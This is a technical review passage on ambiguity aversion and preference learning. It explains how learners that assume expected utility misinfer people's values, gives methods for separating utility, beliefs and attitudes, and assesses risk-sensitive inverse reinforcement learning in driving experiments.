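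Ambiguity aversion can break this condition. Let θ be the reward the bettor gets per dollar, and suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 but uses her maxmin values. If θ is positive, the known-urn bet for $80 is worth 40θ to her and the unknown-urn bet for $100 is worth 35θ. If the amounts are fines instead of prizes, θ is negative and her worst prior is the one that makes the $100 fine most likely, so the known-urn bet is still worth 40θ but the unknown-urn bet is worth 65θ. She is more likely to choose the known urn in both cases. Her probability of choosing it therefore falls to ½ as θ rises to zero, then increases again as θ becomes positive.

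The condition does hold if the learner knows that she wants money and has an upper limit for θ, but the guarantee is too weak to help. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 0.3 and its true value is 0.2. She takes the known-urn bet 73% of the time, whereas the learner's model with even odds predicts 12%. The divergence is about 1.0 and c is about 3.7, so the theorem guarantees that the squared error is at most 0.54. But the squared error cannot exceed 0.09 in this range anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The learner would estimate θ = 0, which means that she does not care about money.

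Hong and colleagues also tested in practice how errors in the learner's model of a person affect the reward it infers. In their grid-world tasks, a simulated person tried to reach a goal of unknown value, past lava and a less valuable stopping point, while underestimating a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Other simulated people were short-sighted or, in a lunar-landing game, still learning to steer. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the landing game, and the reward estimate improved steadily as the learner's model moved closer to that policy. None of these tests involved ambiguity aversion, but they suggest that a more accurate model of the person would usually improve the estimate.

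Skalse and Abate object that the theory behind this optimism assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Both groups still agree that a poor model of the person can do serious harm. In simulations for *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also found that a learner that knew how the person was irrational did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Wrongly assuming that model affected the results far more than which irrationality the person had.

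### Risk aversion estimated from asset prices

Economists face the same problem when they infer attitudes to risk from financial markets. Investors are rarely told the odds, as Epstein and Schneider (2010) note in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*. The best-known puzzle is the equity premium, the extra return that American shares have paid over safe assets. The standard model can explain it only if investors are implausibly averse to risk.

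Jeong, Kim and Park (2015), in *Does ambiguity matter?*, estimated investors' risk aversion with and without ambiguity aversion in the model. They used a version of the maxmin model extended over time, in which the premium on shares has roughly this form:

premium = compensation for risk + κ × volatility of returns

The number κ limits how far the investor's priors can be from the central one. Setting κ to zero leaves only the central prior, so risk aversion has to account for the whole premium, just as the exponent of 0.66 has to account for the bettor's whole discount.

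Jeong and colleagues report their results as relative risk aversion, which is 1 − a for a power function. The bettor's true value is 0, but the learner that assumed even odds estimated 0.34. For investors, Jeong and colleagues estimated about 1–8 with ambiguity aversion in the model and 7.4–15 without it. With power utility, someone with a relative risk aversion of 1 would give up about 0.5% of her wealth to avoid a fair coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10%. She would give up 3.7% at 8 and 5.8% at 15. Ambiguity aversion could explain up to 45% of the average premium.

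In the 2009 version of the paper, Jeong and colleagues used American data from 1960 to 2006 and got estimates of 2–5 and 6–14. They concluded that leaving out ambiguity can bias estimates of risk aversion upward.

Studies using the smooth model support the same conclusion. *Ambiguity in the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2015) reports an ambiguity parameter between 25 and 60 and considerably lower risk aversion. In *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018) estimated three smooth models from American market and consumption data and found risk aversion and ambiguity aversion clearly distinct in all three. Two of the models fitted better, and one worse, than a leading model without ambiguity aversion, in which investors worry about persistent changes in economic growth.

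These studies show that the estimate of risk aversion depends heavily on whether the model allows for ambiguity. They cannot measure the size of the error, because nobody knows investors' true risk aversion and the models treat the whole market as one representative investor. The data may not even distinguish risk aversion from ambiguity aversion. *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture by the economics teaching project QuantEcon, describes a model of an extremely risk-averse investor that makes exactly the same predictions as a model of a much less risk-averse investor with modest doubts about her own forecasts.

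The two explanations still imply different ways to make people better off. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) point out that economists had used asset prices to estimate how much people would gain from a steadier economy. If most of the apparent risk aversion is doubt, the prices instead contain information about how much people would gain from knowing which model of the economy is right.

The same confusion would lead a learner to offer the bettor the wrong kind of help. If it thought her exponent was 0.66, it would exchange her $100 bet on the known urn for a sure $36, although the bet is worth $50 to her. It would also assign no value to telling her that the unknown urn is half red and half black, even though knowing this would raise the value of her bet on that urn from $35 to $50.

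### When the misreading does no harm

If the person knows all the odds, both in the choices the learner sees and in those it makes for her, ambiguity aversion has no effect. Other departures from expected utility can still matter, such as those Allais found in his subjects and Halevy found with compound lotteries.

The misreading is also harmless if new choices are similar enough to the old ones. The learner with an exponent of 0.66 values any single-colour bet on the unknown urn at 35% of its prize, just as the bettor does. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate a person's behaviour and using it to find out what she wants. For imitation, the learned reward need not match her real aims.

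It can be hard to tell whether a new choice is similar enough. A ticket on the same urn that pays $100 on red and $20 on black is worth $48 to the bettor. The learner that undervalued her known-urn bets would overvalue this one, at about $55, because it does not account for her wanting equal payoffs across the colours.

New information can also change a familiar choice. For example, the rater's dislike of a treatment with unknown odds became a penalty in the learned reward. A clinical trial could later establish the odds and remove her objection, but the penalty would remain until new comparisons corrected the reward.

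No study seems to have measured how large these errors are in a deployed preference learner, though researchers have known about the problem for some time. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, cited Ellsberg's urns when they criticised the field for assuming that people minimise expected cost. The worked examples describe an invented bettor, the theorems mostly concern worst cases, and the market studies estimate the preferences of a representative investor, so none of them show how much a typical person would lose if a learner made choices for her. Dembo and colleagues' estimates suggest that most people are less averse than the bettor, so the learner's errors about them would usually be smaller.

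## What can choices reveal about values, beliefs and attitudes?

A learner that allows for ambiguity aversion can avoid the errors of an expected-utility learner, but it has more to estimate: a utility function, the person's beliefs, and her attitude to unknown odds. A quantity is identified if unlimited data on the available choices would determine it. Utility is usually identified if some choices have known odds. Beliefs and attitude are harder to separate, because someone who is very unsure about an urn's contents but only mildly dislikes doubt may pay the same for a bet on it as someone who is slightly unsure but strongly dislikes doubt.

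### Learning utility first

The basic strategy is to learn a person's utility from choices with known odds, then hold it fixed while learning how the person treats unknown odds. The maxmin bettor values a $100 bet on the known urn at $50, so the learner infers that her utility is linear. When she then values the same bet on the unknown urn at only $35, the learner cannot attribute the lower value to risk aversion, so it avoids wrongly inferring a utility exponent of 0.66.

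This works only if the same utility function applies to bets with known and unknown odds. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, measured the utility of 75 economics students twice, once with an urn of five red and five black balls and once with a ten-ball urn of unknown mix. They could not reject the hypothesis that utility was the same in both cases. The bets were hypothetical because they involved large losses, and a sample of this size could have missed a small difference. The students also weighed losses more heavily than gains, so a learner needs known-odds choices that involve both.

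### Matching probabilities

A matching probability compares unknown odds directly with known ones. To find it for red in the unknown urn:

1. Offer a choice between $100 if the ball is red and a known 20% chance of $100.
2. Raise the known chance in small steps until the person switches to it.
3. The chance at which she switches is her matching probability.

When a person chooses between an ambiguous bet and a lottery with known odds, utility cancels out if both have the same two prizes. Suppose a bet pays $100 on red and nothing otherwise, and two people judge it by its lowest expected utility over priors for red from 0.35 to 0.65. One has linear utility and values the bet at $35, while the other has square-root utility and values it at $12.25. Both switch from the bet to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning $100 rises above 35%.

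A single matching probability doesn't separate belief from attitude, since 0.35 for red could mean that the person expects few red balls. If she also gives 0.35 for black, that belief can't explain both answers.

### Ambiguity indices for natural events

An experimenter can usually assume that people find the colours in an urn equally likely, but can't assume the same about tomorrow's weather. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem with two indices that do not require knowing the person's beliefs. The experimenter chooses three events, exactly one of which will happen, and asks for six matching probabilities: one for each event and one for each pair.

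The example uses the alpha-maxmin bettor whose matching probability is 0.7p + 0.1 for an event with central probability p.

| Tomorrow will be | Central probability | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Colder | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| About the same | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Warmer | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Colder or about the same | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| Colder or warmer | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| About the same or warmer | 0.8 | 0.66 |

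The single events average 0.333 and the pairs average 0.567. The indices are:

- Aversion: b = 1 − 0.333 − 0.567 = 0.10
- Insensitivity to likelihood: a = 1 − 3 × (0.567 − 0.333) = 0.30

Both are zero for an expected-utility maximiser. Her beliefs do not affect either one because the probabilities of the three single events always add up to 1 and those of the three pairs to 2. If she had thought warmer weather much more likely, her six answers would have changed but the averages would not.

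For this bettor, a equals the width of the range of probabilities that her priors give each event, and her α is ½ + b/(2a) = ⅔. The indices can therefore distinguish some combinations of α and priors that bets on two colours cannot. Three versions of the maxmin bettor value every ticket on the two-colour urn the same, but their valuations would differ if the urn held balls of three colours in an unknown mix.

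| α | Width of each range | Matching probability, one of two colours | One of three colours | Two of three colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The separation depends on having three ambiguous events and assuming that every event's range is equally wide. In the portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed, one of the three states had known odds. As a result, they point out, an α of ¾ with every possible prior fits exactly the same choices as an α of 1 with a narrower set of priors.

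A later paper, *Belief hedges*, generalises the idea. It describes sets of events whose unknown probabilities cancel out, and derives indices that are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity. The indices still mean different things in different theories. In models with several priors, the index *a* measures how much ambiguity the person perceives, whereas in other theories it describes how she weighs events.

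Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, tested the first reading. He asked people for their best guess of the chance of various weather events and for a range showing how precise they thought it was, then measured both indices. People who stated wider ranges tended to have a higher *a*, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54. When the events were further in the future, *a* rose most for those whose ranges widened most. The aversion index *b* was unrelated to the ranges. This is good evidence that *a* reflects perceived ambiguity, but *a* may also reflect how carefully people think, since time pressure raises it.

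### The tradeoff method

Sometimes a learner sees no choices with known odds. For example, a patient may have views about an operation that will probably succeed without being able to state the probability. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), showed that utility can still be measured by using the same event in every question, so that its weight cancels out.

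Suppose a person has square-root utility and maxmin priors for red from 0.4 to 0.6. The learner knows neither fact.

1. Ticket A pays $100 on red and $16 on black. Ticket B pays only $4 on black. Ask how much B must pay on red to be as good as A. She answers $169.
2. Raise A's payment on red to $169, leave the payments on black alone, and ask again. She answers $256.

If w is the weight she gives red, the two answers imply

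w × (U(169) − U(100)) = (1 − w) × (U(16) − U(4)) = w × (U(256) − U(169)).

So U(169) − U(100) = U(256) − U(169), whatever w is. The step from $100 to $169 is worth as much to her as the step from $169 to $256. If her utility is a power function, only the square root fits. A learner that wrongly set w to ½ would reach the same answer.

This works only if the weight stays constant. In the maxmin model, the weight is constant only while red always pays more than black, or always less, because otherwise the worst prior changes. In the smooth model, the weight shifts with the payments. The bettor with linear utility, a square-root φ and priors of 0.2 and 0.8 would answer $127.77 and then $155.91 if black paid $20 on ticket A and nothing on B. A learner would infer an exponent of 0.94 from these answers instead of 1, which is still closer than the 0.87 it gets by assuming even odds. Mistakes also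 accumulate, since each answer is used in the next question.

### Bets that mix known and unknown odds

Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, proposed a way to find a person's range of priors for a single event. Choose a number q between 0 and 1 and offer three options:

- a chance q of a prize if the ball is red
- a chance 1 − q of the same prize if it is black
- a chance q × (1 − q) of the prize whatever the colour

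The third option is a mixture of the other two in which the ambiguity cancels out. An expected-utility maximiser always values it between the other two, so she never strictly prefers it to both. The table shows the maxmin bettor's chance of winning under the worst prior in the range 0.35 to 0.65.

| q | Red | Black | Mixture | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 10.5% | 21% | Red |
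| 0.6 | 21% | 14% | 24% | Mixture |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 25% | Mixture |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 24% | Mixture |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 24.5% | 21% | Black |

With finer steps, she would choose the mixture whenever 1 − q lay between 0.35 and 0.65, which is exactly her range of priors. In the full version, people split lottery tickets between the two colours in any proportion.

Under the smooth model, the method recovers only part of the range. The bettor with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and a square-root φ splits her tickets only when 1 − q is between 0.4 and 0.6. Schmidt proves that larger prizes bring the measured range closer to the true one if φ is curved enough everywhere, but the square root does not meet this condition. The method also uses random payment, and the range would look too narrow for anyone who hedged across the questions.

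In a small experiment, Schmidt found that people perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock exchange, and about another participant's choice in a game, as about an Ellsberg urn.

### Three explanations of one price

People who differ in both beliefs and attitude can be almost impossible to tell apart by their choices. Suppose three people with linear utility each value a $100 bet on either colour at $45. The first two follow the smooth model with equal weight on two priors, and the third follows the maxmin model.

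| Attitude | Possible chances of red | $100 bet | Same bet plus a sure $100 | Splits tickets when 1 − q is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root φ | 0.2 or 0.8 | $45.00 | $148.48 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| Logarithmic φ | About 0.28 or 0.72 | $45.00 | $148.41 | 0.405 and 0.595 |
| Maxmin | 0.45 to 0.55 | $45.00 | $145.00 | 0.450 and 0.550 |

All three also have a matching probability of 0.45. Adding a sure $100 distinguishes the maxmin bettor, whose ambiguity premium stays at $5 while the others' fall to about $1.50. The two smooth bettors remain less than eight cents apart, and no ticket that pays between nothing and $100 on each colour separates them by more than nine cents. People's answers vary by far more than that, so in practice no amount of this kind of data would show whether someone has wide beliefs and a moderate dislike of ambiguity or narrower beliefs and a stronger dislike.

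Other kinds of choice separate them easily. One is a bet on the contents of the urn. The first person would pay $25 for a ticket that wins $100 if the urn holds fewer than 25 red balls out of 100, and the second would pay nothing. Another is the bet on red after news about the urn. If both learn that it holds at least 25 red balls, the first rules out 0.2 and now values the bet at $80, while the second has nothing to rule out and stays at $45.

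*Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) generalizes this observation. A person's choices before any news do not generally determine her beliefs about the possible mixes, but her choices after different pieces of news do if she updates by Bayes' rule. A learner that observes people only before they receive any news misses this evidence.

Another difficulty with the smooth model is that its parameter α depends on the scale of utility. If φ(x) = −e^(−αx), a person with α = 0.1 when utility is in dollars has α = 0.001 when it is in cents, and makes the same choices. Ahn and colleagues pointed out that α and the scale of utility enter the model only as a product. A learner can fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the utility of nothing to 0 and of $100 to 1 for everyone, but the α it infers then has meaning only under that convention.

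Dembo and colleagues found that the same problem arises when testing the smooth model without assuming a formula for utility. For a given α, the kinked model turns a person's choices into linear inequalities that a computer can check. In the smooth model, φ acts on expected utilities, so the inequalities are nonlinear even when φ and μ are known. Dembo and colleagues therefore tested only the kinked model.

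One can also test for a property that many models share. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give an efficient test of whether a set of choices could have come from a preference that favours mixtures. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion is a property of this kind. Choices that fail the test count against all the models that assume such a preference, but passing is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion, because expected-utility maximisers pass too.

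### Has the attitude changed, or the perception?

A learner that follows someone over time may see her become less ambiguity-averse as she becomes better off. Ozbek shows how choices could reveal whether her attitude or her perception has changed. For example, an urn might hold 20, 50 or 80 red balls out of 100, and a person can bet on the mix and the colour together.

1. Start from a sure amount. If the mix is 20 red, pay her $4 more on red and $1 less on black. A small trade at this rate leaves her indifferent in both directions, which reveals that she gives red a probability of 0.2 under that mix.
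2. Now pay her a little more if one mix is true and a little less if another is. The trades that balance reveal how likely she thinks each mix is and how φ curves near that amount.
3. Repeat both steps starting from a larger sure amount. If the probabilities differ, her perception has changed. If only the curvature of φ differs from what one common φ would give, her attitude has.

The procedure needs at least three possible mixes, so that the third can absorb the net effect of a trade between the other two. It also assumes that she distinguishes the same mixes at every level of wealth. Its questions are far more detailed than those preference learners normally use, and Ozbek's paper is purely theoretical.

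### Values or departures from rationality?

All these methods assume that the person pursues what she wants in a way the learner can model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner observes the policy p(R) perfectly, but does not observe p or R separately.

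Behaviour then rules out no reward function. For any reward function R, some planner produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores R and does whatever the person does. More observations cannot help, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. In the worst case, an AI that maximises one of the reward functions that fit could do at least half as much harm as the worst possible policy.

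One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and argue that in any reasonable programming language some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. For a bettor who always takes the known urn, they include:

- She wants nothing and takes the known urn out of habit.
- She wants only to do what she in fact does, and succeeds.
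- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

A realistic account is more complex than these because it has to describe her biases as well as her goals. Reversing it gives an account of similar complexity, in which she hates money and always picks what she likes least.

A learner therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot deduce from behaviour. For bets on urns, a short list is enough:

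1. She wants more money rather than less.
2. Only the money matters to her, and not which urn it comes from or whether she knew the odds.
3. When she knows the odds, she maximises expected utility.
4. Her utility function is the same when she does not know the odds, and she deals with them according to a particular model, such as maxmin.

The first two assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, the third makes utility identifiable, and the fourth makes the set of priors identifiable. Observed choices can show that the third and fourth fit badly. They cannot establish the first, because the bettor who hates money would make the same choices, but few people would object to that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

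The second assumption is more controversial. For the maxmin bettor, a ticket that pays r dollars on red and b dollars on black is worth its average payoff minus 15 cents for every dollar of difference between r and b. These values fit a person who wants only money and judges each ticket by its worst prior. They equally fit an expected-utility maximiser who thinks red and black equally likely, but who also wants peace of mind and would pay 15 cents to avoid the worry caused by each dollar that depends on the colour. Both descriptions give every ticket on the urn the same value. If she wants only money, her caution may be a mistake in how she pursues it, but if she also wants peace of mind, her caution is part of what she wants.

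### What an AI would need to know

What an AI needs to infer from a person's choices depends on what it knows that she does not. If it has counted the balls and can tell her the mix, it needs only her utility function, not her earlier beliefs or her attitude to ambiguity.

If it has only the information she has and chooses among similar bets, it needs her utility function and her matching probabilities for likely and unlikely events, measured separately for gains and losses. It does not need to work out how much of her caution comes from her beliefs and how much from her attitude. Confusing the two smooth bettors would cost either of them at most nine cents on a ticket worth up to $100.

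The division matters once the AI has evidence of its own that doesn't settle the exact odds. Suppose it learns that the unknown urn holds either 20 or 80 red balls, with equal chances, and tells both smooth bettors. The bettor with the square-root φ still values the $100 bet at $45, but the one with the logarithmic φ now values it at $40. If the alternative is an $85 bet on the known urn, worth $42.50 to each of them, the AI should choose the unknown urn for the first bettor and the known urn for the second. To know this, it would need to have seen them bet on the contents of an urn or respond to news.

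No further bets would settle whether the maxmin bettor's caution is a value or a mistake, yet the answer determines even a simple choice made for her, such as between $80 on the known urn and $100 on the unknown one. An AI that treats her caution as part of what she wants will take the $80 bet, while one that treats it as an error and thinks the colours equally likely will take the $100 bet.

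## Which learning algorithms allow for ambiguity aversion, and how well do they work?

Most preference learners that allow for attitudes to risk still use a single probability distribution, so they cannot fit Ellsberg's choices. The main exception is risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a set of distributions from a person's behaviour. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the field's first attempt to cover both risk and ambiguity with a general model based on axioms. In driving simulators, the method usually predicted people's behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did. But it uses the same set of distributions for risk and ambiguity, which makes it hard to treat Ellsberg's two urns differently.

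### Coherent risk measures

The method describes outcomes by their cost, and a function ρ gives each uncertain cost Z a single number that the person tries to keep low. For a risk-neutral person, ρ(Z) is the average cost. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that ρ is a coherent risk measure, an idea that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues introduced in finance in 1999. Such a measure satisfies four axioms:

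1. Monotonicity: if Z is no higher than Z′ in any state, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
2. Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost a gives ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for every λ ≥ 0.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

The fourth axiom means that the ρ of two uncertain costs combined is never higher than the sum of their separate ρs. If winnings are negative costs, the maxmin bettor with priors from 0.35 to 0.65 gives a $100 bet on either colour in the unknown urn a ρ of −35. The separate ρs add up to −70, but holding both bets guarantees a $100 win, so their combined ρ is −100, which is better.

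With finitely many states, ρ satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a closed, convex set 𝒫 of distributions for which

ρ(Z) = max Σ q(s) × Z(s), taking the maximum over all distributions q in 𝒫.

The person therefore judges each action by its highest expected cost over the distributions in 𝒫. If utility is minus cost, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which judges an action by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. The second and third axioms make ρ respond linearly to cost, but cost need not be linear in money or distance. If 𝒫 contains only one distribution, the person is risk-neutral about cost.

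Majumdar and colleagues noted the resemblance to the maxmin model. They also cited an experiment by Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2010), in which that model did better than several other models on one-off decisions.

### Inferring the set from behaviour

The learner starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed choice to rule some out. Suppose a driver has to follow closely behind a car that may brake, and she keeps a gap of d metres, between 0 and 10. The gap gives her a loss of d²/2, plus a further 10 × (10 − d) if the car brakes. Her priors for the probability of braking range from 0.35 to 0.65. The learner is given the losses but not the priors.

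1. If the probability of braking is v, the expected cost is d²/2 + 10v(10 − d). This is lowest when d = 10v.
2. A higher chance of braking always raises her expected cost, so her worst prior is 0.65 and she keeps a gap of 6.5 metres.
3. The learner looks for the probabilities that would make 6.5 metres the best gap. Only 0.65 does, and the expected cost is then about 43.9.
4. The learner rules out every probability under which a 6.5-metre gap would have a higher expected cost than this. These are the probabilities above 0.65.

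If her choice was optimal, step 4 never removes a distribution in her set, because she judges the gap by the highest expected cost in that set. With more than two outcomes, several distributions may make the observed choice best, and the learner uses the one with the highest expected cost. It finds this distribution by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and computers do this quickly.

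From this choice, the learner can infer only the top of the driver's range. To find the bottom, it would need to see her choose when she does worse if the car does not brake, just as it needs to see bets on both colours for the unknown urn.

The costs are often unknown too. The learner then models cost as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the cars and how abruptly the driver accelerates. Expected cost now contains products of unknown weights and unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. Treating each product as a single unknown makes the problem linear again, but the learner can then separate the weights from the probabilities only approximately.

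In an extended version of the work, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh and colleagues proved that the learner can predict every action exactly after enough observations. The proof assumes known costs, a single decision at a time, a person who always chooses optimally, and some technical conditions. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the learned set was close to the true one after about 20 choices.

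The pruning method handles human mistakes badly. If the driver once let the gap shrink to 3 metres by accident, the learner would rule out every probability above 0.3, including all of her actual priors, and no later choice could bring them back. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledged that the same problem arises if someone's attitude changes during the demonstrations.

Pruning also becomes too hard to compute when a person plans several decisions ahead, because the learner never sees how she would have responded if events had turned out differently. For sequences of decisions, Singh and colleagues therefore used maximum likelihood instead. They fixed the directions of the set's boundaries in advance, let their positions vary, and put worst-case cost into the Boltzmann formula:

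P(action) is proportional to exp(−β × ρ(cost of action)).

The learner fits the boundaries and the cost weights together. One bad choice no longer permanently removes part of the learned set, but that set may now omit part of the person's true set.

### Predicting how people drive

Majumdar and colleagues tested the pruning method on ten people who used a joystick to follow another car in a simple game. Every two seconds, the leading car made one of five movements at random. It slowed down only 2.5% of the time, but participants did not know the odds. The learner was trained on one minute of each person's driving and tested on another. The table compares the learner's errors in predicting the gap between the cars with those of a model that minimised average cost.

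| Participant | Set of distributions | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The new method was more accurate for eight of the ten participants, and cut the error by nearly a third for participant 10. But it doubled the error for participant 9, whose inferred set covered almost every possible distribution, perhaps because one minute of driving had not ruled out enough of them. Because of this failure, the average error is only slightly lower for the new method (5.85) than for the risk-neutral one (5.96). Without participant 9, the averages are 5.2 and 6.0.

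Singh and colleagues ran a more realistic version with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten people and a minute each of training and test data. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car kept going, accelerated or braked, each with 30% probability, or changed lanes, with 10% probability. The maximum likelihood method predicted the gap better than the risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22% and by about 11% on average.

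The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. The method inferred that this driver considered probabilities of braking from about 0.5 to 0.85, well above the true 0.3. The two models inferred similar cost weights for this driver, so the improvement came mainly from the set of probabilities. The method still made some poor predictions when the cars were far apart, such as predicting that the driver would brake too early. When the cars were close enough to risk a collision, it correctly predicted braking, whereas the risk-neutral model favoured trajectories that would have brought the cars closer together. For a driver who stayed only about three car lengths behind, the two models did about equally well.

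These results show that allowing for pessimism helps, but they don't show that the learner needs a set of distributions to do so. The risk-neutral model used the true frequencies of the leading car's movements, which the drivers did not know. The range inferred for the most cautious driver does not include the true chance of braking. A learner that assumed this driver minimizes expected cost, but estimated one subjective probability of braking, might have predicted the driver almost as well. In the simple example, an expected-cost driver who thinks the leading car has a 65% chance of braking keeps the same 6.5-metre gap as the maxmin driver.

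The experiments also did not compare known odds with unknown odds. Singh and colleagues point out that participants could have used practice to learn roughly how the leading car behaved, so one can describe the task as involving either risk or ambiguity.

### Why the two urns need different treatment

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2019) explains Ellsberg's choices by letting the set for the unknown urn contain every distribution. This fits the preference for the known urn, but it makes a bet on the unknown urn worth nothing. People in Halevy's experiment valued that bet only 17–20% less, on average, than a bet on the known urn. A narrower set, such as the bettor's range of 0.35 to 0.65, also fits Ellsberg's choices and gives the unknown-urn bet a positive value.

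A deeper problem is that the method doesn't make the set shrink to a single distribution when a person knows the odds. Coherent risk measures can also describe a dislike of known risks. One standard example is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a second bettor knows that an urn is half red and judges bets by their average payoff over the worst 77% of outcomes. A $100 bet on red pays nothing in 50 of those 77 percentage points and $100 in the other 27, so it is worth $35 to him. The corresponding set of probabilities for red again runs from 0.35 to 0.65.

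If this second bettor thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, he values every ticket on it the same as the maxmin bettor does. A learner that saw only choices between tickets on the unknown urn could not predict whether a given bettor would pay $35 or $50 for a bet on the known urn.

To separate the two bettors, the learner needs states that distinguish the urns. It could use four, one for each pair of colours drawn from the two urns. Every distribution in the maxmin bettor's set would then give red in the known urn a probability of ½, while the probability of red in the unknown urn would vary from one distribution to another. For the second bettor, the probability of red in the known urn would vary too. Bets on both urns would reveal this difference. With these states, the method can represent an Ellsberg chooser.

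To predict the person's choices about a new urn, the learner would still need a rule that connects their set of priors with their information. Gajdos and colleagues proposed one such rule, which shrinks the set of possible priors towards its centre by an amount that depends on a fixed taste parameter ε. The table gives the value of a $100 bet on red under three assumptions, with linear utility.

| Urn | Same set for every urn | Every possible prior (ε = 1) | Shrunken set (ε = 0.3) |
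|---|---|---|---|
| Half red | $35 | $50 | $50 |
| Unknown mix | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| Between 35 and 65 red balls out of 100 | $35 | $35 | $45.50 |

Only the rule in the last column combines Ellsberg's preference with a moderate discount and a response to partial information. To use this rule, the learner needs information about what the person knows. Economists who fit multiple-prior models to people's choices can get this from the experiment's instructions. Dembo and colleagues, for example, knew that every participant had learned the chance of one state but not the chances of the other two. A learner that watches someone drive or shop has no such information.

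The person's information also changes as she learns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt, but assume that her set stays fixed. They let the learner influence the situations she faces. In their driving task, the learner controls the leading car and favours manoeuvres that are likely to provoke a response that prunes the set in a direction not yet explored. On six simulated systems, this made learning faster and more consistent.

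With real people, this strategy could change what it measures. The driver learns from each manoeuvre how the leading car behaves, and choosing manoeuvres for their usefulness to the learner changes how often she sees each one. Her set may therefore have changed by the time the learner has found its limits. Chen and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing manoeuvres only in simulation, because participants tended to change their driving style between sessions.

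### Later methods that use one distribution

Inverse decision theory infers how seriously a person takes two kinds of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), use the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are:

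- Treat: (1 − q) × c
- Do not treat: q × (1 − c)

The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c. A learner that knows q for each patient can estimate c from the value of q at which the doctor starts treating. Decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy provide no information about c, so uncertainty makes the doctor's values easier to learn. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the learner can sometimes recover c when the doctor ignores part of the evidence.

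The method cannot represent an Ellsberg chooser, because it assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss under a single probability distribution and that the learner knows this distribution. Laidlaw and Russell list both assumptions among its limitations. Suppose a doctor's c is 0.3, so she thinks a missed heart attack is a little over twice as bad as needless treatment. For patients whose odds are unclear, she allows for any probability from 0.7q to 0.7q + 0.3 and judges each decision by its worst case. She therefore treats these patients whenever q is above about 0.13. The learner would infer that she thinks a missed heart attack is nearly seven times as bad as needless treatment.

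Laidlaw and Russell propose testing for unfairness by estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. Grouping patients by whether their odds are well documented or unclear could reveal the error. For this doctor, the estimates would be 0.30 with well-documented odds and 0.13 with unclear odds. If she minimises expected loss when she knows the odds, 0.30 is her real trade-off.

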